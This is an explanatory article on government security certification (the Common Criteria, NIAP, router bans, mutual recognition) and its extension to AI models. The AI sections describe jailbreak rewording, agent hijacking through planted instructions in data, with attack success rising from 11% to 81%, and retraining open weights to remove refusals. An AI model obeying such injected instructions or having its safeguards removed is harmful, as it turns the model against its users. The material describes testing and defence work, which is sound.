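# Government security certification of AI models and trade rivalry

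## What governments do when they test technology for security

Governments have tested computers, network equipment and software for security since the 1980s, mostly for practical reasons. A defence ministry needs to know whether a device will leak its secrets, and a consumer regulator wants to keep easily hacked devices out of the shops. The tests have also served trade interests, since a government can write requirements that its own firms meet easily or publish results that embarrass a rival country's industry. Since 2025 the US government has extended the practice to AI by publishing tests that compare Chinese models with American ones.

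Arguments about such tests often run together five different acts:

| Act | Who decides | On what evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A laboratory or technical agency | An examination of the product | A report of findings |
| Certification | A body with official standing | The evaluation report, checked against stated requirements | An official statement that the product meets them |
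| Authorisation | The government as a buyer | Usually a certificate, sometimes with further demands | Government agencies may use the product |
| Exclusion | A legislature, ministry or regulator | Who made the product, or where | A bar on sale or use, whatever tests show |
| Comparative evaluation | Whoever runs the test | The same tests on several products | A ranking |

One example is the router, the box that passes traffic between a home or office network and the internet. Public bodies have applied all five acts to it.

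### Evaluation and certification

In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) certifies commercial products for the government's most sensitive systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, runs it. *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), a report by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General, describes the steps. To get a router certified, its maker first picks one of nine approved commercial laboratories. Together they choose a protection profile, a baseline set of security requirements for a class of product (routers fall under "network devices"), and draft a document setting out the requirements for that model. The laboratory then checks the router's security features against the profile, searches public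 records for known flaws, tests for them, and completes the evaluation with a report.

NIAP's staff, rather than the laboratory, decide whether to certify the router. They base the decision on documents, reviewing the laboratory's report for accuracy and completeness. If the report satisfies them, they certify the router and add it to a public list. The maker and the laboratory decide how much of the product to test. If a router also serves as a gateway for encrypted connections, they may submit only one of those two functions, and the certificate then covers only that function.

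How much a certificate matters to a manufacturer depends on the rule a government attaches to it. Singapore, for example, grades internet-connected devices with a security label and bans the sale of home routers that fall short of the first level, which requires unique default passwords, a process for handling reported flaws, and software updates. According to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, the minimum will rise to the second level by the end of 2027, adding secure data storage and stronger authentication. The ministry's stated reason was that attackers had taken over more than 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers, for use in a global network of hijacked machines. These requirements concern the device itself, so Chinese, American and Singaporean manufacturers can all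 meet them by improving their routers.

### Authorisation

In the United States, a purchasing policy separate from certification requires federal agencies to choose from NIAP's list when they buy commercial products to protect national security systems, meaning those used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. The NSA also keeps a shorter list of components that may be combined to protect classified data. NSA's *CSfC Components List* requires some features that NIAP certification does not, so a certified router can still be ineligible for this use.

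Authorisations can be very narrow. DISA's *Department of Defense Information Network (DoDIN) Approved Products List (APL) approval* (2025), a memorandum of 29 December 2025 from the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, approved one series of routers from the American company Arista, with one software release, for one position in the network. It was among the last approvals of its kind. The Pentagon had formally ended the list on 30 September to cut cost and duplicated work, but let testing already under way run to the end of the year, according to DISA's *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025). A buyer can change its conditions for its own reasons even when the product stays the same, and such a change can always affect an authorisation, though not an evaluation report.

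### Exclusion

In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving home routers produced abroad. New radio equipment needs this approval before it can be sold in the United States. (The FCC calls the approval "equipment authorization", but it governs sales to everyone and is not an authorisation in the sense used here.) The FCC (2026) acted on a finding by a group of national security agencies. The rule applies to production in any foreign country, including allies, regardless of the company's nationality, and production includes design, development and assembly. Whether the rule covers a router does not depend on testing it.

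The agencies gave two kinds of reason. The first was dependence, since a country that cannot make its own routers is exposed if supplies stop. Security testing does not address that risk, because supplies of even a flawless foreign router can stop. The second was hacking, for which the agencies cited Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon, three Chinese campaigns against American infrastructure in which attackers had used foreign-made routers. These campaigns are limited evidence that foreign-made routers are less secure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026), a law firm's note, observes that nearly all consumer routers on the American market are made abroad. Nearly all hacked home routers would therefore be foreign-made even if the place of production made no difference to security. The agencies offered no comparison with routers made in the United States.

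A company can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption of up to 18 months. Applicants must disclose their owners, directors and any foreign government influence, list every component with its country of origin, and explain why they do not already build the router in America. They must also submit a plan, with dates, to start or expand manufacturing there and report on it every quarter. The required documents do not include a laboratory report on the router's security, although officials may ask for more.

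The restriction applies only to new models. The FCC said that people could keep the routers they owned and that shops could keep selling models it had already approved. An older foreign router with known weaknesses can therefore stay on sale while its improved successor waits for an exemption. Asus, a Taiwanese company, obtained an exemption until March 2028, according to *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026). TP-Link, which began in China and may be the largest supplier to American homes, had none by late November, even though it had announced plans to assemble routers in Mississippi. The reviews are secret, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether ownership, factories or some technical finding explains the different outcomes.

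Excluding a product can also prevent evidence about its security from being gathered. NIAP does not evaluate products that law or official order already forbids on national security systems, and it may reject a product that is about to be forbidden. The maker then cannot have its product examined under the only American programme whose findings would have official standing.

### Comparative evaluation

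Certification tests whether a product meets a fixed standard, while a ranking only compares products with each other, so the best one may still be poor. In 2020 a team at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, downloaded the current software of 127 home routers from seven large manufacturers and ran it through an automated analysis tool. The institute's *Significant security flaws detected in Home Routers* reports that all of them had flaws and that 46 had received no security update in the previous year. It also reports that AVM took security more seriously than the other manufacturers, and that Asus and Netgear were in some respects more reliable than D-Link, Linksys, TP-Link and Zyxel.

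AVM is a German company, but its first place in a German institute's ranking is not evidence of bias. The study also has a good defence against that suspicion, because the team examined the same software that every customer could download, so doubters and competitors could examine it too. But the result was plainly useful to AVM, whether or not anyone intended it to be. The ranking could still influence customers even though the institute had no power to bar the other six companies from the market.

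### What there is to test in an AI model

The AI models at issue produce text and code in response to requests. Their behaviour comes from their weights, many billions of numbers that are adjusted as the model is trained on huge amounts of data. Engineers can often tell what a router will do by reading its source code. They learn far less from reading a model's weights, so testers mostly give the model tasks and record what it does.

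Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a website or app in which the developer has added standing instructions to the model, filters that inspect requests and answers, and records of what users type. The safeguards that make the system refuse harmful requests can be in the model or in the service around it. For example, a developer may train the model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and may also run a filter that blocks the question before it reaches the model.

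Which of these things a tester can examine depends on how the developer releases the model. With a closed release, the weights stay on the company's servers, so outsiders test the model and the service together, and the company can change either overnight. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. This gives testers a fixed copy that others can test again, but the developer loses control over how the model is used. The download doesn't include the developer's filters, and a user with modest skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers an app and also publishes its weights. The app sends what users type to DeepSeek, while a hospital can run the weights on its own isolated computers without sending the company any data. A safety finding about the app may therefore not apply to the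 downloaded model.

Three kinds of test are common: benchmarks, jailbreak tests and agent hijacking tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred programming problems, with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Some evaluators keep their benchmarks private so that developers cannot train models on the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. A jailbreak test measures a model's safeguards. The tester rewords forbidden requests, perhaps as fiction or role-play, and counts how often the model complies. An agent hijacking test applies to models that act for a user, for example by reading email or running programs. The tester hides instructions in material the agent will read and checks whether the agent follows them as if they came from the user. This attack can work because current agents receive trusted instructions and untrusted data as one stream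 of text.

Two public bodies do much of this testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main contact with industry for testing AI models. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same work for the British government.

A joint experiment by the two institutes shows how much a security score depends on the tester. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic that had resisted hijacking better than most. The testers gave the agent ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as an office, a bank and a travel service, and planted malicious instructions in the data it would encounter. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from both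 institutes then designed new attacks for this model, developing them on one set of tasks and measuring them on another, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Repeated attempts also made attacks more likely to succeed, because a model can respond differently to the same input each time. On five chosen attack tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, though the agent and its weights stayed the same. A fair comparison of how easily two countries' models can be hijacked therefore requires testers to attack both with equal effort, and readers need to know how much effort that was to interpret the gap.

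### The tester's other roles

A private laboratory that tests routers has one obvious conflict of interest, its wish to keep its customers. A state has more, because it buys the products, regulates their sale, and wants its own manufacturers to prosper. Some of its agencies also break into foreign equipment to gather intelligence. The NSA does this while running the American certification programme. Canada has a similar arrangement. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, certificates there come from the Communications Security Establishment, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Combining the roles has an advantage, since people who break into systems know what to look for. But an agency that discovers a flaw in a widely used router may prefer to exploit it secretly, and the maker and its customers have no way of knowing.

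With AI models, the trade interest is explicit. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and when the Commerce Department renamed it, FedScoop judged that its main role was much the same. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed a presidential order, reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". Under its current mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to assess the "capabilities of U.S. and adversary SI systems", oppose foreign regulation that burdens American technology, and work with NIST to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

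The centre's first published comparison, in September 2025, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the Chinese models behind on performance, cost and security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Lutnick, whose department promotes American exports, also drew a lesson for customers from the technical staff's measurements, saying that reliance on foreign AI was dangerous.

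An accurate finding can still serve a commercial aim, because officials choose which models to test, what to compare them with, which weaknesses to look for, and when and under what headline to publish. One of these choices is written into CAISI's mission. It calls for comparing the capabilities of American and foreign systems, but it mentions looking for backdoors (harmful behaviour built into a model that appears only under particular conditions) only in adversaries' systems. Such a search could establish that a Chinese model contains a backdoor, but not that an American model is free of one.

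## What a security certificate claims: the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for examining the security of computer products. NIAP uses it to certify routers, and many other countries use it to certify firewalls, smart cards and operating systems.

### From the Orange Book to a shared standard

In 1970 a Pentagon task force under Willis Ware recommended that government experts inspect any computer that handled classified information. The Pentagon later turned this idea into the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which graded systems from C1 up to A1 by how carefully their makers had engineered them to protect secrets. NSA engineers did the evaluations. *Certification and Evaluation* (Anderson and Fuloria, Cambridge University, 2009) recounts that a maker needed a government sponsor to enter the process and then often waited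 two or three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. A panellist quoted in the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) recalled of systems graded C2 that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain wrote their own criteria, ITSEC. Under ITSEC, government laboratories kept only the highest-level evaluations. Commercial laboratories, which the makers paid and governments regulated, did the rest. In the mid-1990s the four countries merged their criteria with those of the United States and Canada. The Common Criteria Portal's *Common Criteria History* says they wanted to spare makers a new evaluation for each national market. The merged criteria, the Common Criteria, became an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, in 1999.

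The new standard kept the European reliance on commercial laboratories but dropped the Orange Book's exclusive concern with military secrets, so evaluators could assess a product against the threats that mattered for its type. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) reports that the standard has been applied to rubbish bins that identify which household to bill and to devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars.

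### The documents and the levels

Every evaluation starts from a security target, a document in which the maker states what the product protects, against which threats, and by what means. Protection profiles are templates for security targets. The target of evaluation is the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. Everything outside it belongs to the "operational environment", about which the maker may state assumptions. For example, the maker may assume that operators have suitable training, or that nobody will connect the product to an insecure network (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*).

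Functional requirements cover what the product must do, such as record every login, and assurance requirements cover the evidence that it does so. The standard groups the assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). At EAL4, evaluators study the detailed design and part of the implementation, and search for vulnerabilities themselves. At the highest levels, the maker must verify the product's specification mathematically, but *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard does not require the same proof for the program that implements it.

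A level therefore measures how thoroughly evaluators examined the product's claims, and a product with modest claims can reach a high level. A firewall that records every login and is certified at EAL2 may protect its owner better than one certified at EAL4 whose maker claimed nothing about logins.

As with NIAP's router certificates, the maker chooses and pays a licensed laboratory, and a state body reviews the laboratory's report and signs the certificate. In the United States, the NSA took over direction of the scheme in 2002, and since then NIST's only role has been to accredit the laboratories, according to Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). The public can read the security target and a summary called the certification report, but the laboratory's report stays confidential.

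### A firewall goes through

Suppose a company wants a certificate for its firewall, a device that decides which traffic may pass between an office network and the internet. The firewall also encrypts remote workers' connections, and administrators manage it through a web page. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes evaluations for such certificates from the evaluator's side, drawing on public records and on work at an American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. The paper explains how evaluations go wrong but gives no figures for how often. Evaluations typically take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

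The company first draws the boundary of the target, which might include the traffic filter and the management page but not the remote connections. It might also assign some security functions to the environment, such as by stating that a separate company directory will check passwords. The evaluators then assume that password checking works. Janovsky and colleagues found an extreme case in a certified network camera, whose certification report stated that "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection.

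The laboratory sets up the firewall by following the company's instructions, because the certificate will apply only to the configuration those instructions produce. Evaluators sometimes get so lost that they have to reset the device and start again. They then run the functional tests, most of which check that the firewall rejects inputs such as a wrong password, a forged digital identity or an outdated encryption method. If the security target lists twelve encryption options and the firewall supports nine, the company must correct one or the other.

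These tests check each requirement separately, so they can miss a flaw that appears only when two functions interact. They also tend to be less thorough where testing is difficult, and a buyer cannot tell from the certificate where that happened. For example, an evaluator can easily attack the firewall from a laptop with test tools, but may struggle to make the firewall itself open unusual connections.

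Under the American profiles, the laboratory searches for known flaws on the assumption that an attacker has limited time, standard equipment and only public knowledge. A ministry may well be buying the firewall to keep out a foreign intelligence service, which has more time, better equipment and knowledge that isn't public.

If the state body accepts the report, it certifies one version of the firewall in one configuration. The company may fix a serious flaw a month later, and customers must then choose between the certified version and the fixed one. National schemes have a shorter procedure for extending a certificate to an updated product, but Patel argues that it is too slow to keep pace with attackers. Customers can also leave the certified configuration by accident, for example by switching on an old encryption method for one client and forgetting about it.

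### Windows 2000 and the Infineon chips

Microsoft announced an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002 (Redmond Channel Partner, *Windows and Common Criteria*, 2003). The best-known criticism came from Shapiro, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University. His *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* quoted the protection profile behind the certificate, which assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and threats no worse than "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. Shapiro took this to mean that customers should not connect Windows to the internet, use email on it or install software they did not fully trust.

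Shapiro also went too far in writing that EAL4 did not require evaluators to examine the software at all. The official description, which jim (2002) quoted on a cryptography mailing list, includes analysis of a subset of the implementation and an independent search for vulnerabilities. Shapiro was developing a research operating system meant to do better, though he conceded in the article that no fuller profile for operating systems existed and that Linux met no higher standard. His criticism of the profile still holds, because even careful evaluators could only establish that Windows met requirements unsuited to most of its users.

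In 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in a software library for chips from the German company Infineon. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, and the flaw let an attacker compute some private keys from the matching public ones. A weak profile does not explain the flaw. Bank cards, passports and security keys contain chips of this kind to protect secret keys even from a thief who has the device, and laboratories examine these chips at some of the most demanding levels.

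Estonia's identity cards, which citizens also used to vote online, had the flaw, but the government understood the problem only in early September 2017, shortly before municipal elections. Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed why it took so long. A notice from an Austrian company had gone to all EU members in June, but it named two certified card products and not Infineon. Estonia's cards contained a different certified chip with the same library, so following the references from those two certificates would not have led to Estonia's cards.

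The second Infineon flaw affected the chips' digital signatures. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed how to copy a YubiKey, a small device that proves its owner's identity when logging in. The key signs a message by computing

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where d is the device's permanent secret, h is a digest of the message, k is a secret random number for this signature only, and N is a public constant. The signature consists of r, which the device derives from k, and s. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula and obtain the permanent secret:

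d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

The time Infineon's library took to compute k⁻¹ varied slightly with the numbers involved, and Roche measured this variation in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The attack needed a few minutes with the opened device, about a day of computing, and equipment that Roche thought could cost as little as €10,000. Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations, all at the top two levels of vulnerability analysis.

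The practical danger was limited because an attacker had to get hold of the device and usually needed the owner's password as well. Roche therefore advised people to keep using their keys. Infineon had a tested patch about three months after Roche reported the flaw. Some products certified by the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity office, had to be recertified with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Still, the case casts more doubt on the value of certificates than Windows 2000 does. A careful customer could have seen the limits of the Windows certificate by reading its profile, but could not have learned of the Infineon flaw from the certification documents, because the faulty calculation was within the scope of the evaluation and the evaluators had missed it.

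### Flaws across thousands of certificates

To estimate how common flaws are in certified products, Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. They wrote a program to match these records, by maker, product name and version, with the National Vulnerability Database, a public American list of known flaws. They found at least one flaw for 88 of the active certificates (about 5%) and 274 of the archived ones (about 7%).

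The true shares are almost certainly higher, because the program could link only 684 certificates, 13% of the total, to a product in the database, and smart card makers seldom report flaws there. In a manual check of 100 certificates, 89% of the proposed links were correct.

Of the flaws in the study, 59% became public after the product's certification. The other 41% were already public, but this does not necessarily mean the laboratories were negligent, because a maker can patch the certified copy of a product while the database still lists that version as vulnerable.

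The team also asked whether products that were evaluated more thoroughly were more secure. Excluding smart cards, they compared each product's assurance level with the flaws that became public while its certificate was valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. The correlation with assurance level was −0.02 for the number of flaws, which is indistinguishable from no relation, and −0.28 for their average severity. For the vulnerability analysis requirement alone, the figures were −0.08 and −0.34. Products that were examined more closely thus had about as many known flaws as others, but somewhat milder ones. The closer examination may not be the reason, because companies willing to pay for a higher level may also build more carefully.

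Certificates also depend on one another, since a laboratory evaluating a bank card can rely on the existing certificate for the chip inside it. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) traced the references among 5,394 certificates and found that at least a tenth of all certified products rely on a dozen components. The most widely used component was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, on which 77 other certified products depended, directly or through another product. Reusing certificates saves a great deal of repeated testing, but a flaw that one laboratory misses can affect dozens of later certificates.

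### Who pays the laboratory

Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings do. Certification is a good example. It exists because buyers cannot judge a product's security themselves, but the maker chooses and pays the laboratory. The maker wants a quick evaluation with few awkward questions, and if the laboratory misses something, the buyer suffers most of the harm. Laboratories that compete for makers' business therefore have a reason to be lenient.

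The standard's designers foresaw this, so a state body signs the certificate and can withdraw a laboratory's licence. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and reported that stricter laboratories complained of losing customers.

National interests can make such discipline even harder. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours. Britain and Germany considered the French proposals insecure and thought they favoured French suppliers. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their industry and had a British laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then object only by casting doubt on a laboratory it had licensed, and it let the matter go.

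The terminals on which shoppers enter their card PINs show what can happen without government certification. The relevant profile required that tampering with a terminal should cost at least $25,000. Murdoch and colleagues defeated a popular model by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the model, but no government body had reviewed the work, and the British banks' trade association would not release the report or name the laboratory. The association called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated", which few shopkeepers would distinguish from "certified".

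These cases show that the incentive exists and has sometimes done damage, but not how much, since neither paper compares flaw rates between strict and lenient laboratories. In defense of the scheme, NIAP's director, Jean Schaffer, told a conference in 2004 that evaluation had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products and had added or extended security features in about 40%, according to a report quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2004). Schaffer also said that every product evaluated so far had been approved. A perfect pass rate is consistent with companies repairing whatever the laboratories found, but also with laboratories being reluctant to fail a paying customer. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, summed up one academic review as judging the scheme bad but better than any other way of evaluating security products.

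NIAP, the American authority, eventually removed much of the choice that made leniency possible. It replaced assurance levels with "exact conformance", under which every product in a category must meet the same protection profile, no more and no less, and the laboratory must follow test steps published in advance. The countries behind the standard agreed in 2012 to move towards shared profiles, and the 2022 revision added exact conformance to the standard. A firewall maker can no longer get an American certificate by choosing a weak set of requirements, and a laboratory that skips a prescribed test is easier to catch.

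But the reform has limits. The maker still chooses and pays the laboratory. No profile can prescribe how to find an unknown flaw, so, as Patel notes, the depth of the search still depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. A single profile also gives more power to whoever writes it, and the French tachograph industry had gained its advantage from the way a profile was written.

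### Applying the method to an AI model

A firewall's profile works because it can list what the firewall must do, and a tester can check each item. Patel points out that a machine-learning component has no such list, because it learns its behaviour from data, and people discover its typical failures rather than specifying them in advance. Testers can check a requirement such as "the model refuses to help make a nerve agent" only on a sample of requests, because a user can ask for that help in endless wordings and languages, or in small steps that each look harmless.

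Narrower systems are easier to certify. The certification body TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz have proposed a scheme that begins with low-risk systems trained on labelled examples, for which testers can at least know the right answer. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), a review of such schemes, notes that the scheme's detailed catalogue of requirements is not public, so outside auditors cannot use it to certify systems.

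Models are also harder to certify because their responses to the same request can vary between runs. A firewall that rejects a forged identity once will normally reject it again, so one test can be enough. With a model, if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Even 300 refusals in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate for that request is below about 1%. A certificate would therefore have to state a failure rate and a number of attempts, and somebody would have to decide how low a rate is acceptable.

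Common Criteria evaluators have to specify in advance how much time, skill and equipment they assume an attacker has. This practice carries over well to AI models, because the results of the hijacking tests by CAISI and UK AISI depended heavily on the attacker's effort.

Updates are a harder problem for hosted models than for firewalls, because the provider can change a model without customers noticing. For software that changes this often, Patel considers certifying the process that produces each release, with spot checks, or certifying only a stable core. Either would give less assurance than a certificate does now, and no national scheme has a workable version of either yet. Open-weight models fit the existing method better, because a customer can check that a downloaded file is identical to the one the laboratory examined. But the certification would cover that file only when used with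 the instructions, settings and filters from the test, and would no longer apply if someone trained the model further.

The ordinary software around a model, which handles logins, encryption and stored conversations, already suits the Common Criteria. A company could have that software certified and leave the model itself out of the evaluation. The certificate would be accurate, but a customer who saw only the word "certified" could easily assume it covered the model's answers too.

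## When one country accepts another's certificate

Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's certificates without testing the products again. This spares makers repeated evaluations and lets small countries without their own laboratories obtain certified products. But each government then relies on foreign laboratories and officials that it doesn't control.

### The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

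Agencies from 13 countries adopted the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement in May 2000. Its text, Common Criteria (2000), states the aim of letting members buy and use a certified product "without the need for further evaluation". Some members both issue certificates and accept those of others, while the rest only accept them and may be unable to evaluate products themselves.

By August 2025 the arrangement had 36 members, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Half of them issue certificates, and Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Turkey and Malaysia among the issuers. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts foreign ones. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to overall security, and that few British buyers or developers wanted certificates.

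A country that wants to issue certificates needs the consent of every existing member. Its certification body must also pass a "shadow certification", in which experts from other members follow its work on a product. After that, members are supposed to assess each issuing body at least every five years. The body must monitor its laboratories and make sure they work impartially. A Japanese official who accepts a German certificate therefore usually has no direct knowledge of the laboratory that examined the product. The official relies on the German body to supervise the laboratory, and on other members to have checked the German body.

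The commitment to accept certificates is weak, because members only "plan to recognise" them and no court can enforce the arrangement. A member may decline a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national or international law, or if the product will protect classified information. If members disagree about a certificate and cannot settle it by negotiation or in the management committee, any of them can stop recognising it and notify the others.

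Until 2014, members recognised evaluations up to assurance level EAL4. A new version of the arrangement, ratified that September, lowered the limit to EAL2, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. The limit does not apply to products that follow a collaborative protection profile, which experts from several countries write together. A German firewall certified at EAL4 without such a profile counts in Japan only as EAL2, so Japan need not credit the German laboratory's study of the detailed design.

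### Why high-assurance products stayed outside

The members wrote in 2000 that governments would probably buy some sensitive systems under separate agreements. A government that relies on a foreign certificate loses little if the laboratory was careless in testing an office printer, but careless testing of a device that encrypts military messages could expose secrets for years. The state that signed the certificate might also be reading those secrets.

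High-assurance evaluations are also harder to compare between countries, because they depend more on the evaluators' judgement. The members acknowledged that no criteria could cover every case. Shared profiles leave less to judgement, which is probably why the 2014 version gives them more generous terms. High-assurance evaluations also require the maker to hand over detailed designs, which would help an attacker as much as an evaluator.

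Smaller groups of countries have gone further. A European agreement, SOG-IS (2010), provides for recognition at higher levels in particular technical domains, such as smart cards. Under ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, France and Germany accept each other's fixed-time certificates, which are based on shorter evaluations with a set amount of working time. But European governments have been cautious with classified information even among themselves. SOG-IS's *Accord SOG IS de 1999* (1999) did not require members to recognise certificates for products that would protect it.

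### Four premises

The argument for accepting a foreign certificate instead of testing at home rests on four premises:

1. Both countries test against the same criteria.
2. The foreign laboratory, and the body that supervises it, are as competent as those at home.
3. Neither has a motive to favour the product, such as wanting to help a company from its own country.
4. Neither has a secret duty to a state that wants the product to be weak.

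If all of these are true, a second test would only repeat the first, so the accepting country loses nothing by skipping it. If any of them is false, the certificate may still be accurate, but the accepting country has less reason to believe it.

Favouritism causes the most trouble between allies, as it did between Britain, Germany and France in the tachograph dispute. Recognition can make this worse, because a maker may apply in any country that issues certificates, including one with a lenient scheme, and every other member is expected to accept the certificate. A member that complains also risks weakening an arrangement that its own exporters use.

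Strictly speaking, allies do not meet the condition about secret duties either, because intelligence agencies run the American, Canadian and Spanish schemes, and Greece's member is its National Intelligence Service. Other members accept their certificates anyway, presumably because they expect the secret duties to be directed at someone else and because they can decline certificates for classified uses. In practice, an ally only has to believe that the foreign agency does not want to weaken products the ally will use. Allies can never be certain of this, since they also spy on each other.

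Even allies lack settled criteria for AI models. The joint hijacking tests by CAISI and UK AISI suggest that two competent institutes working separately could easily reach different results.

Rivals can belong to the same arrangement when little is at stake. India issues Common Criteria certificates, and Pakistan, a member represented by its Ministry of Defence, recognises them on paper, within the 2014 limit. Pakistan may still refuse them for classified uses.

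### China

China has adopted the Common Criteria standard but does not belong to the recognition arrangement. Chinese evaluators can work from the same standard as everyone else, so a difference in criteria cannot explain why China is outside the arrangement.

Incompetence is not a convincing explanation either. For years the United States let Chinese laboratories test most of the phones, cameras and other radio devices sold to Americans. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) notes that American organisations accredited such laboratories. This record shows that American regulators could check a Chinese laboratory's competence when they wanted to. It does not prove that Chinese laboratories would do well at security evaluation, because searching a design for unknown flaws is less routine than measuring radio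 signals.

The arrangement's checks could not establish whether a Chinese laboratory would report a flaw that its government wanted to keep secret. Experts who watch a body certify one product can see whether its staff are competent, but staff who would overlook a flaw on orders could still work properly while being watched. Discovering the flaw later would not prove bad faith either. Evaluators missed the second Infineon flaw for years with no sign that a laboratory had hidden it, and a deliberate omission would have looked the same from outside.

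The Chinese government has the same problem in reverse. If it joined, it would be expected to accept certificates from a programme that the NSA runs. Either government can therefore refuse to recognise the other's certificates without believing that the other's engineers are worse than its own.

China's exclusion keeps Chinese testers out of the system, but Chinese companies can still obtain certificates that members recognise. Recognition depends on which country issued the certificate, not on where the maker comes from, so a Chinese company can have its firewall evaluated in Spain or Singapore, for example.

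### From distrusted products to distrusted laboratories

The FCC has gone further and barred testers over their ties to certain governments. Before a company can sell a phone or camera in the United States, a laboratory usually has to test whether the device interferes with other radio equipment or exposes users to too much radio energy. A private certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to approve the device. Accreditation bodies check that the laboratories are competent, but the FCC noted that these checks do not cover national security or other aspects of trustworthiness.

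These tests do not look for weaknesses that hackers could use, so a dishonest laboratory could not hide one simply by falsifying its radio measurements. The FCC was worried partly because the approval process is also supposed to keep out equipment that the government has banned. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said that trusting a Huawei laboratory with this "doesn't sound like a smart bet", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Votes to Block Foreign-Controlled ‘Bad Labs’*. The FCC also worried that laboratories could pass on confidential details of products, which they often see months before the products go on sale.

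Under the rule the FCC adopted in May 2025, a laboratory loses its recognition if a "prohibited entity" owns at least 10% of its shares or votes, or otherwise controls it. Prohibited entities include companies on several American sanctions and security lists, and governments that the Commerce Department classes as foreign adversaries, such as those of China, Russia and Iran. Laboratories must report every holding of 5% or more. The rule applies wherever the laboratory is, so the FCC could bar one in Texas with a Chinese state shareholder while recognising a privately owned one in Shenzhen.

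By April 2026 the FCC had moved to withdraw or refuse recognition for 23 laboratories, according to its release (FCC, 2026). In November it removed another, SGS-CSTC in Shenzhen, because of a state-owned stake, as D'Attaray (2026) reported in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*. The ownership rule requires no evidence of misconduct, but the FCC's case against SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, concerned what the laboratory had done. The FCC began proceedings after investigators obtained an admission about the laboratory's submissions, according to Telecompaper's *FCC bars Chinese test lab from delivering US certification testing*.

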